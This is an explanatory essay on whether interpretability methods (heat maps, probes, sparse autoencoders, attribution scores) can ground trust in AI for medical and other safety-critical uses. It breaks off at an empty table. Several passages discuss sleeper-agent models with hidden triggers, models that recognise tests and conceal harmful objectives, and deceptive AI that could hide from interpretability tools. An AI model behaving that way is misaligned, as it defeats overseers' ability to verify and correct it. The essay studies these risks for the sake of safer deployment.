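# How reliable interpretability claims are as grounds for trusting AI in safety-critical use

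## What an interpretability claim is, and what a safety case needs from it

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies how a model gets from its input to its output. The field exists because engineers do not write the rules that a neural network follows. They choose an architecture and a training procedure, and the procedure adjusts the network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until the network does well on a large set of examples. Nobody can simply read the resulting rule off the weights. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that people decide how these models learn, but not what they learn.

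An interpretability claim is a statement about which part of a model or its input produced the model's behaviour. One example is "The classifier reported pneumonia because of the shadow in the left lung." A much more ambitious example is "This language model contains no mechanism for deceiving its users." Such claims matter outside research because people offer them as reasons to rely on AI in safety-critical work, where an error can injure or kill.

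A developer might show a hospital a heat map from a classifier that reads chest X-rays. The map colours the X-ray red where the image influenced the diagnosis most, and the red lies over the lung. The developer says doctors can use the model safely because it bases its diagnosis on the lung and not on some marker in the corner of the film. *Improving disease classification performance and explainability of deep learning models in radiology* expresses the same hope in general terms, that explainability methods should ensure a model did not work from unrelated features.

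### From the heat map to "safe to use"

The developer's argument needs four premises, and the map itself supplies none of them.

1. The map reflects what the model used.
2. What the map shows for the inspected images also holds for the images that nobody inspected.
3. A model that uses the lung gives dependable diagnoses.
4. The person who reads the map draws the right conclusion from it.

The map comes from a second calculation, which runs on top of the classifier and adds its own simplifications. A program that coloured the middle of every chest film red would also seem to show that the model relies on the lung, whatever the model actually used. So the first step is to check whether the map matches what the model does.

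The choice of images also limits what an interpretability claim can support. In *PulmoX-Net*, a paper on a classifier that sorts chest radiographs into nine categories, clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps, all from images that the model had classified correctly. That sample doesn't show what the model relies on when it errs, or when the images come from another hospital's machines. Barez and colleagues describe a similar gap when only part of a model is examined. Suppose a team searches 30% of a language model's computation for a mechanism of deception and finds none. The mechanism could still be in the other 70%. They say the team should report that it found nothing in the part it examined, and state how large that part was.

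A classifier can be undependable even when a heat map accurately shows that it relies on the lung area of an X-ray. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, which appears over the lung on the X-ray. A classifier that had learned to detect drains would produce a heat map centred on the lung and score well on X-rays of treated patients, but it would miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

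Finally, the reader may trust an explanation too much. A doctor may take "the model looked here" to mean "there is disease here", or may check the film less carefully because the display looks convincing. Psychologists call the second tendency automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output when it should have been questioned.

These doubts add up. If a hospital were 90% sure of each of the four premises, and the premises were independent, it could be only about 66% sure that all four were true (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

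### The main families of method

Most methods produce post hoc explanations, which are computed for a model that was not built to be understood. The heat map is a form of feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to an output. A heat map of these scores laid over an input image is called a saliency map. The simplest version computes, for every pixel, how much the model's pneumonia score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Grad-CAM, the method in *PulmoX-Net*, instead uses one of the network's last layers, which retains only a coarse grid of the image, so its maps are blurry. Both kinds of map show which parts of the input mattered but not what the model did with them.

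A probe is a small classifier trained to read a given property from a network's activations, the numbers each layer produces as it processes an input. To find out whether the X-ray model registers chest drains, a researcher records its activations on films with and without drains and trains the probe to tell the two groups apart. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, and the information may be present even if the probe fails. A flexible enough probe can also learn meaningless patterns, so careful researchers train a second probe on random labels and report the difference in accuracy between the two.

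With a probe, the researcher has to name the property first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does without the name. It is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, drawn from a large set:

x ≈ W·z + b

Here x is the list of d activations at one place in the model for one input. W is a table with d rows and m columns, where m is usually several times d. Each column is one feature (not in the sense used in "feature attribution"). The list z holds m coefficients, one per feature, nearly all of them zero for any given input, and b is a fixed offset of d numbers. Training reduces both the squared difference between x and its reconstruction and the total size of the coefficients in z, which is multiplied by a constant that sets how strongly training favours zeros. For a made-up example with d = 2, suppose x is (2.1, 1.0). The SAE uses the feature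 (1, 0) with coefficient 1.5 and the feature (0.6, 0.8) with coefficient 1, and b is (0, 0.1). The weighted features plus b add up to (2.1, 0.9), which misses x by 0.1 in the second number.

A person or a language model then labels each feature, perhaps as "edge of a rib", after looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. The label is an interpretability claim and can be wrong in more than one way. Barez and colleagues point out that an SAE may reproduce the activations through a different computation from the model's own, and that a feature with a clear human meaning may have no effect on the output.

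Interventions on internal components test causation more directly. The researcher overwrites the activity of one component, such as a neuron or an SAE feature, with zero, an average value or a recording from another input, and measures how the output changes. The survey defines a necessity score as 1 minus the ratio of performance with the component overwritten to normal performance. If a classifier's performance falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the component's necessity is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or about 0.67. To measure sufficiency, the researcher overwrites everything except the component and measures how much performance remains. A low necessity score does not prove that a component is unused, because networks often have backup routes that take over when one part fails.

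Language models can also write accounts of their own reasoning, called self-explanations. These include the chain of thought, the intermediate steps that many models write out before they answer. Self-explanations are appealing mainly because anyone can read them. But the text is itself an output of the model, and nothing guarantees that it matches the computation behind the answer. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference on AI safety, notes that the chain of thought does not always represent how the model arrived at its answer.

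The alternative to all of these is an inherently interpretable model, one simple enough in structure that a person can follow its calculation directly. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, suggest testing whether a person could work out the same outputs from the inputs in a reasonable time. A short decision tree passes this test, but other designs pass only in part. A concept bottleneck model, for example, first predicts a list of named findings, such as fluid around the lung, and then makes its diagnosis from that list. Some newer versions also let unnamed information through, which recovers accuracy but means the list no longer accounts for the whole diagnosis. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs verifying like any other. Their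 example is attention, the mechanism by which language models weight the words of a text. Researchers at first took the weights for a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on that reading.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and warranted trust

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person. An explanation can have either quality without the other, and it is dangerous when it is plausible but not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but false explanation of why the model made it.

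An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful. In one hypothetical example, a system claims to mark the words in a text that were important to a model's answer. It actually marks random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users find the marked content words more convincing, so they accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. Their decisions improve because the marks signal whether the answer is right, even though every explanation is false.

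Expert approval has the same weakness. A radiologist who approves of a heat map has checked it against her own idea of where the disease lies, not against how the model reached its output. If the model has learned to rely on chest drains or film markers, a faithful map should look wrong to her. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) therefore counts implausible explanations as the really useful ones. A developer who picks methods by how sensible their maps look will tend to discard these explanations.

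Faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it leaves something out, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a determined critic will always find inputs on which a given method goes wrong. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. This question is also more useful for safety, because a hospital needs the method to work on its own patients' scans and can tolerate failures on unrelated images.

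A similar distinction separates trust, which is a person's attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) tie both to a "contract", a stated behaviour that the user expects, such as correct diagnoses on adult patients. Trust is warranted when the system's actual ability to keep the contract causes that trust. In their example, well-funded projects tend to have both good models and polished interfaces, but a user who trusts a model because of its interface would go on trusting it if the model got worse.

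This suggests an experiment in which researchers measure users' trust, make the model worse or better, and measure trust again. In the X-ray case, the hospital would put a weaker classifier behind the same display. If the doctors' trust stayed the same, it came from the heat map rather than the classifier's performance. Under this definition, even trust in an excellent classifier can be unwarranted, and doctors who hold such trust avoid harm only by luck.

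### Explanations and detectors

Some uses of interpretability do not need a true explanation. Suppose a probe reads the X-ray classifier's activations and raises an alarm when the classifier is probably about to make a mistake. The hospital can test the probe without knowing why it works, like a blood test, by running it on cases where the answer is already known. Sensitivity is the share of real flaws that a method finds, and the miss rate is the share it misses. If the classifier got 200 test films wrong and the probe raised an alarm on 170 of them, the probe's sensitivity is 85% and its miss rate is 15%. The hospital also needs to count false alarms on films that the classifier got right.

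Barez and colleagues defend probes on this ground for "sleeper agents", language models with a harmful behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger appears in the input. A probe that separates triggered inputs from ordinary ones is useful as a filter even if researchers learn nothing from it about how the behaviour arises.

A detector therefore doesn't depend on two of the developer's premises, the one about what the model used and the one about whether using it is a good sign. It still depends on the other two, that the scores hold on new films and that somebody responds sensibly to the alarm. People can also start treating a detector's output as an explanation without noticing. When a probe raises no alarm on an input, that is a test result with a known miss rate, but concluding from it that the model has no hidden objective is an interpretability claim. The survey lists judging a model's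 safety from probing results among the inappropriate uses of probes.

### Evidence about the evidence

Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power have long had to show that a system is safe before they run it. One established way to do this is to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It has a claim ("the classifier does not raise the rate of missed collapsed lungs when used as a second reader for adult patients in this hospital"), an argument that breaks the claim into smaller ones, and evidence for each of these. The stated use is part of the claim, so a safety case for a classifier used as a second reader does not cover one that works alone at night.

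In such a case, the heat map would support one of the smaller claims, perhaps that the classifier does not rely on marks unrelated to disease. It would then serve as a measuring instrument, and its readings would count for little until someone had shown that it works, just as engineers would not accept a boiler's pressure reading from an uncalibrated gauge. Song and colleagues define this quality, validity, as how well a tool measures what it is claimed to measure. Ward and Habli, who offer a reusable argument pattern for this part of a safety case, likewise ask for separate evidence that the method is faithful enough in its setting. They warn that it may not be, because several quite different explanations can fit the same model equally well, and some explanations change markedly after a small change to the input.

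Evidence about a method could itself need evidence, and so on without end, unless the method can be checked on a case where the right answer is known independently. Ground truth for an explanation is independent knowledge of what the model really uses, which researchers can use to score the explanation. They have a few ways to get ground truth or come close to it. A known-answer test runs the method on a model or dataset built so that the right explanation is known in advance. A randomisation test runs the method on a model with random weights, which has learned nothing, to see whether it still returns a convincing result.

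| What the explanation is checked against | What the tester knows | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| A model or dataset with a planted rule or flaw (known-answer test) | The rule or flaw, because the tester put it there | Whether the method does as well on flaws that arise by themselves |
| An inherently interpretable model | The actual calculation | Whether success carries over to large networks |
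| A model with random weights (randomisation test) | That the model has learned nothing about the task | Whether a method that passes is right about trained models |
| Interventions on the model in use | The measured effect of changing one part | Effects that backup routes hide, or that depend on the replacement value |
| Experts' marks on the same images | Where the disease is | What the model used |

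The last row, outlines drawn by radiologists, is the easiest to obtain in medicine. Strictly, it does not belong in the table, because the outlines are ground truth about patients, and agreement with them measures plausibility. For deep neural networks, *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* regards ground truth for faithfulness as an open question and advises researchers not to claim faithfulness until someone has settled it. A safety case can be less strict, because it can use partial evidence if it states how partial that evidence is. But planted flaws, simple models and random weights all test the method on something other than the classifier the hospital plans to use. Anyone who cites such a test in a safety case also has to argue that what was tested resembles that classifier in the ways that matter.

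## Whether trust in an AI system requires an explanation of it

If testing a diagnostic classifier's results were enough to justify relying on it, a hospital could avoid the considerable work of checking an explanation method. Philosophers, doctors and computer scientists disagree about whether such tests are enough, partly because they are answering different questions. One is whether an explanation is necessary for warranted trust in a system. Another is whether a good explanation would be sufficient by itself. A third is whether explanations make warranted trust stronger or easier to get, even if people could manage without them. A person can consistently believe that explanations are neither necessary nor sufficient and still want them.

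### The case for readable models

The best-known argument that trust requires an explanation comes from Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). A black box is a model whose calculation is too complicated for a person to follow, or whose owner keeps it secret. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants developers to build inherently interpretable models instead of computing post hoc explanations for black boxes. She objects that post hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model in every respect would be the model. For example, if a short rule reproduces a lender's decisions on 95 of 100 applicants, it is wrong about the other five, and even for the 95 it may reach the same decision from different information.

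*The Secrets of Machine Learning*, a 2019 paper that Rudin co-wrote, disputes many developers' assumption that a readable model would be less accurate. According to the paper, machine learning grew up around low-stakes tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing advertisements, and most people who use it never try to build an interpretable model. Evidence from criminal justice supports Rudin's position. Some American courts consult COMPAS, a proprietary score of how likely a defendant is to reoffend. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026), which mostly argues against Rudin's position, cites a study in which COMPAS did no better than a model with two inputs. But the two-input model worked from a table of facts about each defendant, and nobody has built a readable model that matches a large neural network at writing text. Rudin's advice to use readable models is therefore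 easiest to follow where the inputs are a modest number of named measurements.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* also describes a failure during the California wildfires of 2018, when Google replaced the Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with a black-box model from an outside company. The model rated the air as good in places where other measurements showed it was dangerous. The example is weaker support for readable models than it looks, because people found the error by comparing the model's output with other measurements, without seeing inside the model.

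A 1990s pneumonia project, described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015), provides a better argument for requiring an explanation. Researchers trained models to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. A neural network made the most accurate predictions. But another model, trained on the same records and written as readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The records did show this pattern, because hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment had brought their death rate below that of other patients. A hospital that followed the rule and sent them home would have denied them the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

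The neural network had presumably learned the same thing. The researchers could have corrected it for asthma, but they decided against using it on patients because they couldn't tell what other similar patterns it contained. For the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues trained a model that adds up separate curves, one for each measurement and some for pairs. A doctor can look at each curve and remove one that seems dangerous. The model was about as accurate as the best black boxes they compared it with.

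An ordinary accuracy test would have missed the asthma problem. The test patients would have come from the same hospitals and received the same intensive care, so the asthma rule would have improved the model's score.

Still, the case does not show that an explanation is necessary. A tester who could not see inside the model could have changed the asthma entry in a patient's record from "no" to "yes" and watched the predicted risk fall. Each patient had only a few dozen entries, so the tester could have tried them all. This would not work for an X-ray, where the entries are pixels and no single pixel means anything to a doctor. The readable rule was also not enough on its own to reveal the danger. A reader who knew nothing about hospital practice might have taken the rule for a medical discovery. Doctors saw the danger because they knew, from outside the model, how hospitals treated asthma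 patients.

### Conditions that no test has covered

The asthma case illustrates a more general argument that tests provide little evidence about conditions they didn't cover. Tests can miss some conditions because they are rare. If a classifier fails on one film in 10,000, a test on 3,000 films has about a 74% chance of showing no failures (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). The hospital can reduce that chance by testing more films, but it can't test films from a scanner it hasn't bought yet.

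A jailbreak is an input that tricks a language model into doing what its developer trained it to refuse. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, writes that developers can find jailbreaks only by trial and that there are a huge number to find. He hopes that looking inside the model would let developers block them all systematically. He adds that opacity keeps AI out of many safety-critical uses, because nobody can fully set the limits of a model's behaviour and a few mistakes could do great harm.

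A language model may also recognise that it is being tested. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model hiding an objective during tests produces the same record as one that never had it. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) presents this as a theorem. If a model can recognise evaluations, no finite set of interactions with it can identify its underlying aims.

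How much good test results lower the chance of a hidden objective depends on how often the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose, hypothetically, there is a 1% chance that a model has a harmful hidden objective and behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If such a model would recognise every test, 10,000 good results leave the chance at 1%, because a harmless model would have produced the same results. If it would instead fail to recognise 5% of tests, independently of each other, and misbehave on each of those, it would have a 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, chance of passing 100 tests. After 100 good results, the chance of a hidden objective would then fall to about 0.006%.

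So the argument is decisive only if the model recognises nearly every test. Konrad and colleagues cite a benchmark on which Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, had to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. It scored 0.83, well short of perfect, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92, and more recent models may do better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The second calculation also overstates the value of testing, because it treats failures to recognise tests as independent, whereas a whole batch of tests may contain the same telltale sign.

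Seth and Sankarapu think behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has a capability or to put bounds on its bias, but not to rule out deception or hidden objectives. For that, they think evidence from inside the model is necessary, and they add that interpretability is not yet mature enough to supply it. If both claims are right, nobody can currently have warranted trust that a model has no hidden objective, and developers can't offer today's explanations as the missing evidence.

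### Reliability without an explanation

*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), by the philosopher Alex John London, argues against the idea that trust requires explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before experiments in 1971 showed how it relieves pain. They have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, although how it works is still uncertain. Evidence that the drugs helped patients justified these prescriptions. Many treatments with convincing explanations, meanwhile, have turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that medical AI, like drugs, should be carefully tested on how well it does a stated job.

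The comparison with drugs has weak points. Lithium stays the same and human bodies change slowly, but developers may update a model several times a year, and a hospital's scanners and patients change too. Drug regulators also usually require randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, while many AI systems reach patients without one. London could answer that a developer can freeze a model and test each new version, and that the lack of trials is a reason to run them. That answer is sound, but it makes his conclusion conditional. A hospital may do without an explanation if it has tested the system about as thoroughly as a drug and keeps testing as the model, equipment and patients change.

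Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argue in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021) that a doctor is justified in believing an algorithm's result if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if she doesn't understand the process. They call this theory of knowledge computational reliabilism. They name four kinds of evidence for reliability: checks that the program is correct and fits its purpose, checks that small changes don't upset its results, its record of successes and failures, and the judgement of experts. They also hold that a justified belief doesn't by itself justify acting on it, because treatment decisions also involve the patient's values.

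Any theory of this kind has to specify which cases count when measuring how often the process is right. Suppose the classifier that detects chest drains instead of collapsed lungs finds 99% of collapsed lungs in 900 treated patients and 40% in 100 untreated patients. Its overall sensitivity of 93.1% looks reliable, but it misses most of the patients who still need treatment. The hospital would see the problem if it scored the two groups separately, but someone would first have to think of dividing patients by whether they have a drain. One way to get that idea is from a faithful explanation showing that the classifier relies on drains.

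Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, turns the case against necessity into something close to a proof. He treats a model as a fixed function, which always gives the same output for the same input. He takes the idea of a contract from Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, and has it state the inputs that matter, the tasks, and what counts as success. How far someone should trust the model is then a conditional probability:

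P(the model meets the contract | evidence about its behaviour)

Anyone who can run the model at will can collect evidence of its behavior on any task and any data. Shen presents this as a proof that access to the internals is unnecessary.

The argument assumes an idealised tester who can run the model on every input. A real tester can choose any input but cannot try them all. Even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions. Because the model is a fixed function, repeating a tested input will give the same result, but that is all this property guarantees. It does not help with a model that recognises tests, because inputs in real use differ from test inputs in exactly the clues the model uses to tell them apart.

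Shen accepts part of this. He distinguishes between estimation, where the tester has plenty of data from the contract itself, and inference, where the tester has to reason from other data. He also concedes that testing can take enormous effort in practice. His proof shows that explanations are unnecessary in principle, but whether a particular hospital can do without one depends on how much of the contract it can test.

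### Verification Coverage

Konrad and colleagues argue that the use of an AI system should depend on checks like those applied to surgeons, rather than on an explanation of the system. Hospitals rely on examinations, supervised practice, records of results, liability, and a procedure for taking away a surgeon's licence, without requiring a theory of how her brain reaches decisions. Konrad and colleagues accept that evidence about a model's internals is relevant. They use "open-box fallacy" to mean treating that evidence as the decisive condition for using a system.

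A defender of explanations can reply that colleagues can ask a surgeon for her reasons, and that people have long experience of how other people go wrong. This reply has some force, because a surgeon who operates well on one knee can usually operate on a similar one, while an AI system can do well on one task and badly on another that looks similar. In a field experiment that Konrad and colleagues cite, management consultants did better with AI on many tasks, but on one task beyond the AI's abilities, those using it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than those without it. Konrad and colleagues draw a different lesson from this unevenness, which is that an authority should approve a model only for one use in one setting, never in general.

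To judge a use, they propose a profile called Verification Coverage, which has six components.

| Component | Question | Proposed evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Domain Coverage | How much of the real use falls within the approved use? | Share of logged queries inside the declared scope |
| Verifier Strength | Can someone check the outputs? | A check for each output, and data on how accurate the checkers are |
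| Monitoring Maturity | Would anyone notice failures after release? | A statistically valid surveillance plan |
| Accountability Clarity | Who is responsible? | A named party in the deployment record |
| Contestability | Can affected people get reasons and appeal? | A documented route, with response times and outcomes |
| Revocation Readiness | What would lead to withdrawal? | Thresholds set in advance and a named decision-maker |

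Each component scores 1 if it is present and well enough documented, and 0 otherwise. The overall result is the lowest of the six:

VC_min = min(v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆)

Suppose the hospital has everything in place for its X-ray classifier except a monitoring plan. The average score would be 5/6, or about 0.83, but the minimum would be 0, so nobody may authorise the use until the hospital adds a plan and someone evaluates the system again. Konrad and colleagues chose the minimum because strength in one component can't make up for the absence of another. For example, a clear route of appeal doesn't reveal that the classifier has become less accurate since last year. A full score only means that an authority may consider the system.

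They also use the components to grade existing rules in five fields as high, medium or low, and every field gets at least one low grade. Medicine gets its low grade for monitoring, because a review of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States found a prospective study for surveillance after release in only 62 (9.0%). If a low grade counts as a zero, none of the five fields currently meets the minimum rule. This matters for London's comparison with drugs, which assumes the kind of institutional checking that is incomplete by these grades.

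One weakness of the scheme is that most of its proposed evidence shows that a procedure exists but little about how well it works. A hospital could name a responsible person, write a surveillance plan and set thresholds for a classifier that misses half of all collapsed lungs. Only Verifier Strength directly addresses whether anyone can tell good outputs from bad ones, and a yes-or-no score is a crude measure of that. Konrad and colleagues expect critics to complain of false precision, and respond that evaluators should always report the whole profile and any disagreements among themselves.

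On hidden objectives, they agree that inspecting a model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect deception, and that such evidence is necessary where no other signal is reliable. But they deny that it would be enough, citing a clinical study with a 53-point gap between the hazards a model registered internally and those it acted on. This is close to Seth and Sankarapu's position. In both papers, the need for internal evidence depends on whether someone can check the property from outside the model. A hospital can do without an explanation of a diagnosis because it can check the diagnosis against a later scan, but nobody has a comparable check for the claim that a language model has no hidden aim.

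### Why an explanation is not enough

In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam doubt that current explanation methods are enough to justify trust in a decision about an individual patient. The region that a heat map marks on an X-ray usually contains both useful and useless information, so the doctor has to guess which information the model used, and she often assumes it was the sign she would have used. They recommend thoroughly validating the system on varied groups of patients instead of explaining each decision.

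Ghassemi and her co-authors agree with Rudin that post hoc explanations are a poor basis for high-stakes decisions. But Rudin would replace the black box with a readable model, while they would keep it and test it more thoroughly. Their criticism of heat maps doesn't apply to a short list of rules, because the rules are both the model and its explanation.

However, a perfectly readable model can still be a bad one. Shen compares trusting a model because of its internals with trusting a drug because of the theory behind it. Regulators would not approve a drug on theory alone, and programmers test their software even though they can read every line of it. If a transparent model makes more mistakes on a task than a black box, it is also less trustworthy for that task. Transparency can even do harm, as in an experiment Shen cites where people were worse at correcting the mistakes of an interpretable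 model than those of a black box.

For large language models, the argument that interpretability is not sufficient for trust comes from Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model through its internal components. Nanda used to believe that this research was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, perhaps the only one. He abandons that view in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He is writing about systems much more capable than people, and by high reliability he means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe.

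Nanda agrees that a deceptive AI could say whatever its testers wanted to hear. He objects that people hold behavioural tests to a strict standard and then assume that interpretability would meet it. Current tools leave errors and miss features, and researchers rarely know what is really happening inside a model, so they can't tell how much they have understood. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy, half-learned habits as well as tidier parts. Deception could be in either, although Nanda guesses that it would be in the tidier parts. A capable enough system might learn to arrange its computations so that the tools couldn't read them. These problems make it very hard to prove that a model isn't deceptive.

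One reader replied that the unexplained part need not matter. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could build a new model from the explained parts and leave out the 0.1% that might contain deception. This would turn a post hoc explanation into the kind of readable model Rudin wants. Another reader doubted this was feasible, because explanations so far had captured perhaps 20–50% of even the tiny parts of a model they covered. According to a further reply, a reconstruction made with a sparse autoencoder can carry over unwanted behaviour through the exact values of its coefficients, even when every feature has a sensible label.

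A reader mentioned a deception detector built from simple probes, with a reported accuracy of 95–99%. Nanda replied that he would be shocked if probes exceeded 99% on unfamiliar inputs in a new generation of models, though they might on a well-studied model in a narrow field. He is less certain about the distant future, partly because large numbers of AIs doing research might find methods that people haven't.

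### What explanations can add

Nanda still wants interpretability as one safeguard among several. A weak method is useful if it catches failures that the other methods miss. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of dangerous models and a probe misses 30%. If their misses are independent, the two together miss 6%. If the probe catches nothing that the tests miss, the two together still miss 20%. The benefit depends on how much the misses overlap, which only tests on known cases can measure.

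Interpretability can also improve behavioural tests. Researchers might find the internal signal that a model uses to represent "this is a test", suppress it, and see whether the model behaves worse. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a December 2025 talk, Nanda described how Anthropic had studied its Claude Sonnet model's awareness of being tested, and said that simply adjusting the activations had worked better than more complicated methods. His team now prioritises work that it can check on present-day models, and no longer aims at complete understanding. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he also said he had become "a big convert to probes".

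Shen thinks interpretability is mainly useful for revealing a model's flaws. He mentions an image classifier that recognised chocolate sauce by the spoon beside it. Anyone who learns this can predict, without testing new images, that the classifier will probably fail on chocolate sauce without a spoon. Similarly, a single readable rule in the pneumonia project was enough to keep the neural network from being used on patients. Finding sensible rules in a model is much less useful for showing that it is safe, because even dozens of them can't rule out a dangerous one among the rest.

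Some critics doubt that interpretability contributes even this much for large models. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) claims that the mechanistic approach has failed to give insight into AI behaviour despite years of effort, and attributes this to a mistaken founding assumption. Barez and colleagues, who are much more favourable to the field, warn that heavy investment in it could delay safeguards based on behaviour. They recommend combining any analysis of a model's internals with behavioural tests, deliberate attacks and, where possible, formal proofs. They also advise treating even a carefully checked explanation as the best account the evidence so far supports, rather than as definitive.

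## Mathematical limits on what explanations can establish

Better tools might remove many of the faults that critics find in today's explanations. But researchers have also proved mathematical limits that apply to whole classes of methods, including ones nobody has invented yet. Some of these results rule out a use of explanations altogether. Others allow a use only with an extra assumption, which a developer would have to state and defend.

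### What a feature score can tell a user

Integrated gradients and SHAP are two of the best-known feature attribution methods. Both compare the model's output on an input with its output on a baseline, such as a black image or an average patient, and divide the difference among the features. Integrated gradients moves the input from the baseline to its actual value in small steps and adds up each feature's effect along the way. SHAP switches features from baseline to actual values one at a time and averages each feature's effect over all possible orders.

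Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved a limit on every method that shares two properties with these. The first is completeness, which means that the scores add up to the whole difference from the baseline:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(baseline)

Here f is the model, x is the input, and φ₁ to φ_d are the scores of its d features. If the baseline is a group of inputs, f(baseline) is the average output over the group. The second property, linearity, means that if a model is the sum of smaller models, its scores are the sums of theirs. For example, if a risk model adds one number calculated from a patient's age to another calculated from her temperature, SHAP and integrated gradients base the score for age on the first number alone.

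Bilodeau and colleagues show that a complete and linear method can do no better than random guessing when someone uses its scores to infer how a model behaves. The result holds for any moderately rich class of models, including neural networks.

Two models with a single feature t are enough to show the problem:

f(t) = t  and  g(t) = 3t − 2t²

Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input 1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual input, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both. But at t = 1, f has slope 1 and g has slope −1. Suppose t is a blood measurement and the output is a predicted risk. A doctor sees the score of 1 and concludes that lowering the measurement slightly would lower the predicted risk. If she lowers it to 0.9, f falls to 0.9, but g rises to 1.08.

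No other way of reading the score would help her, because f and g have the same score and any rule she applies to it treats them alike. If she always answers "the risk will fall", she is right 100% of the time about f and 0% about g. If she tosses a coin, she is right half the time about each. The two rates always add up to 100%, as they would if she had never seen the score. With several features, completeness fixes only the total of the scores, so the proof uses linearity to isolate one feature's share.

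The theorem doesn't rule out every way of answering the doctor's question. In a model known to be linear, the score divided by the distance from the baseline is the slope, so it predicts the effect of a change. The slope, which the simplest saliency maps show, also distinguishes f from g, and the theorem doesn't apply to it because it isn't complete. But it is reliable only for very small changes. At t = 1, the slope of g predicts that going back to 0 would raise the output to 2, but the output would actually drop to 0. The doctor could also run the model at 0.9 and check the output. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that once a user has defined the question, running the model repeatedly can outperform many complicated attribution methods.

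So the theorem rules out using a SHAP or integrated-gradients score, by itself, as evidence of what a change to the input would do. To use it that way, a developer has to show that the model is close to linear over the relevant range. The score is still a correct account of the difference from the baseline.

Large scores can also mislead users because a feature can get one without being related to the disease. Suppose the brightness of the lung on an X-ray depends on disease and on how strongly the machine exposed the film, while the brightness of the film's border depends on exposure alone. A good classifier could subtract the border's brightness from the lung's to cancel out the effect of exposure. The border would then get a substantial score, although it has no statistical link to disease. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists SHAP,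 integrated gradients and LIME, which fits a simple model around one input, among the many methods that give suppressors non-zero scores.

A map that marked the border would be faithful, since the classifier does use it, but a radiologist might reject the classifier for relying on an irrelevant part of the film. Readers therefore cannot treat a score as evidence that a feature is associated with the disease, whether they want to praise the model or criticise it.

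Correlated features, such as neighbouring pixels, are a separate problem. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail even on extremely simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also has a positive result for scoring features in groups, so in this case the remedy is to change the form of the explanation.

### When several explanations fit equally well

The models f and g behave differently but get the same explanation. Conversely, one model sometimes has several explanations that contradict each other but pass the same checks. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if the available evidence isn't enough to determine its value, and interpretability researchers have borrowed the term.

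*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment that scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. The researchers deliberately left out the correction for making many comparisons, and an otherwise standard analysis found parts of the brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. Interpretability methods can similarly find convincing explanations in networks with random weights. The paper distinguishes four ways an explanation can fail. The examples below are hypothetical, and a "circuit" is a part of a network that researchers think produces a behaviour.

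| Failure | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
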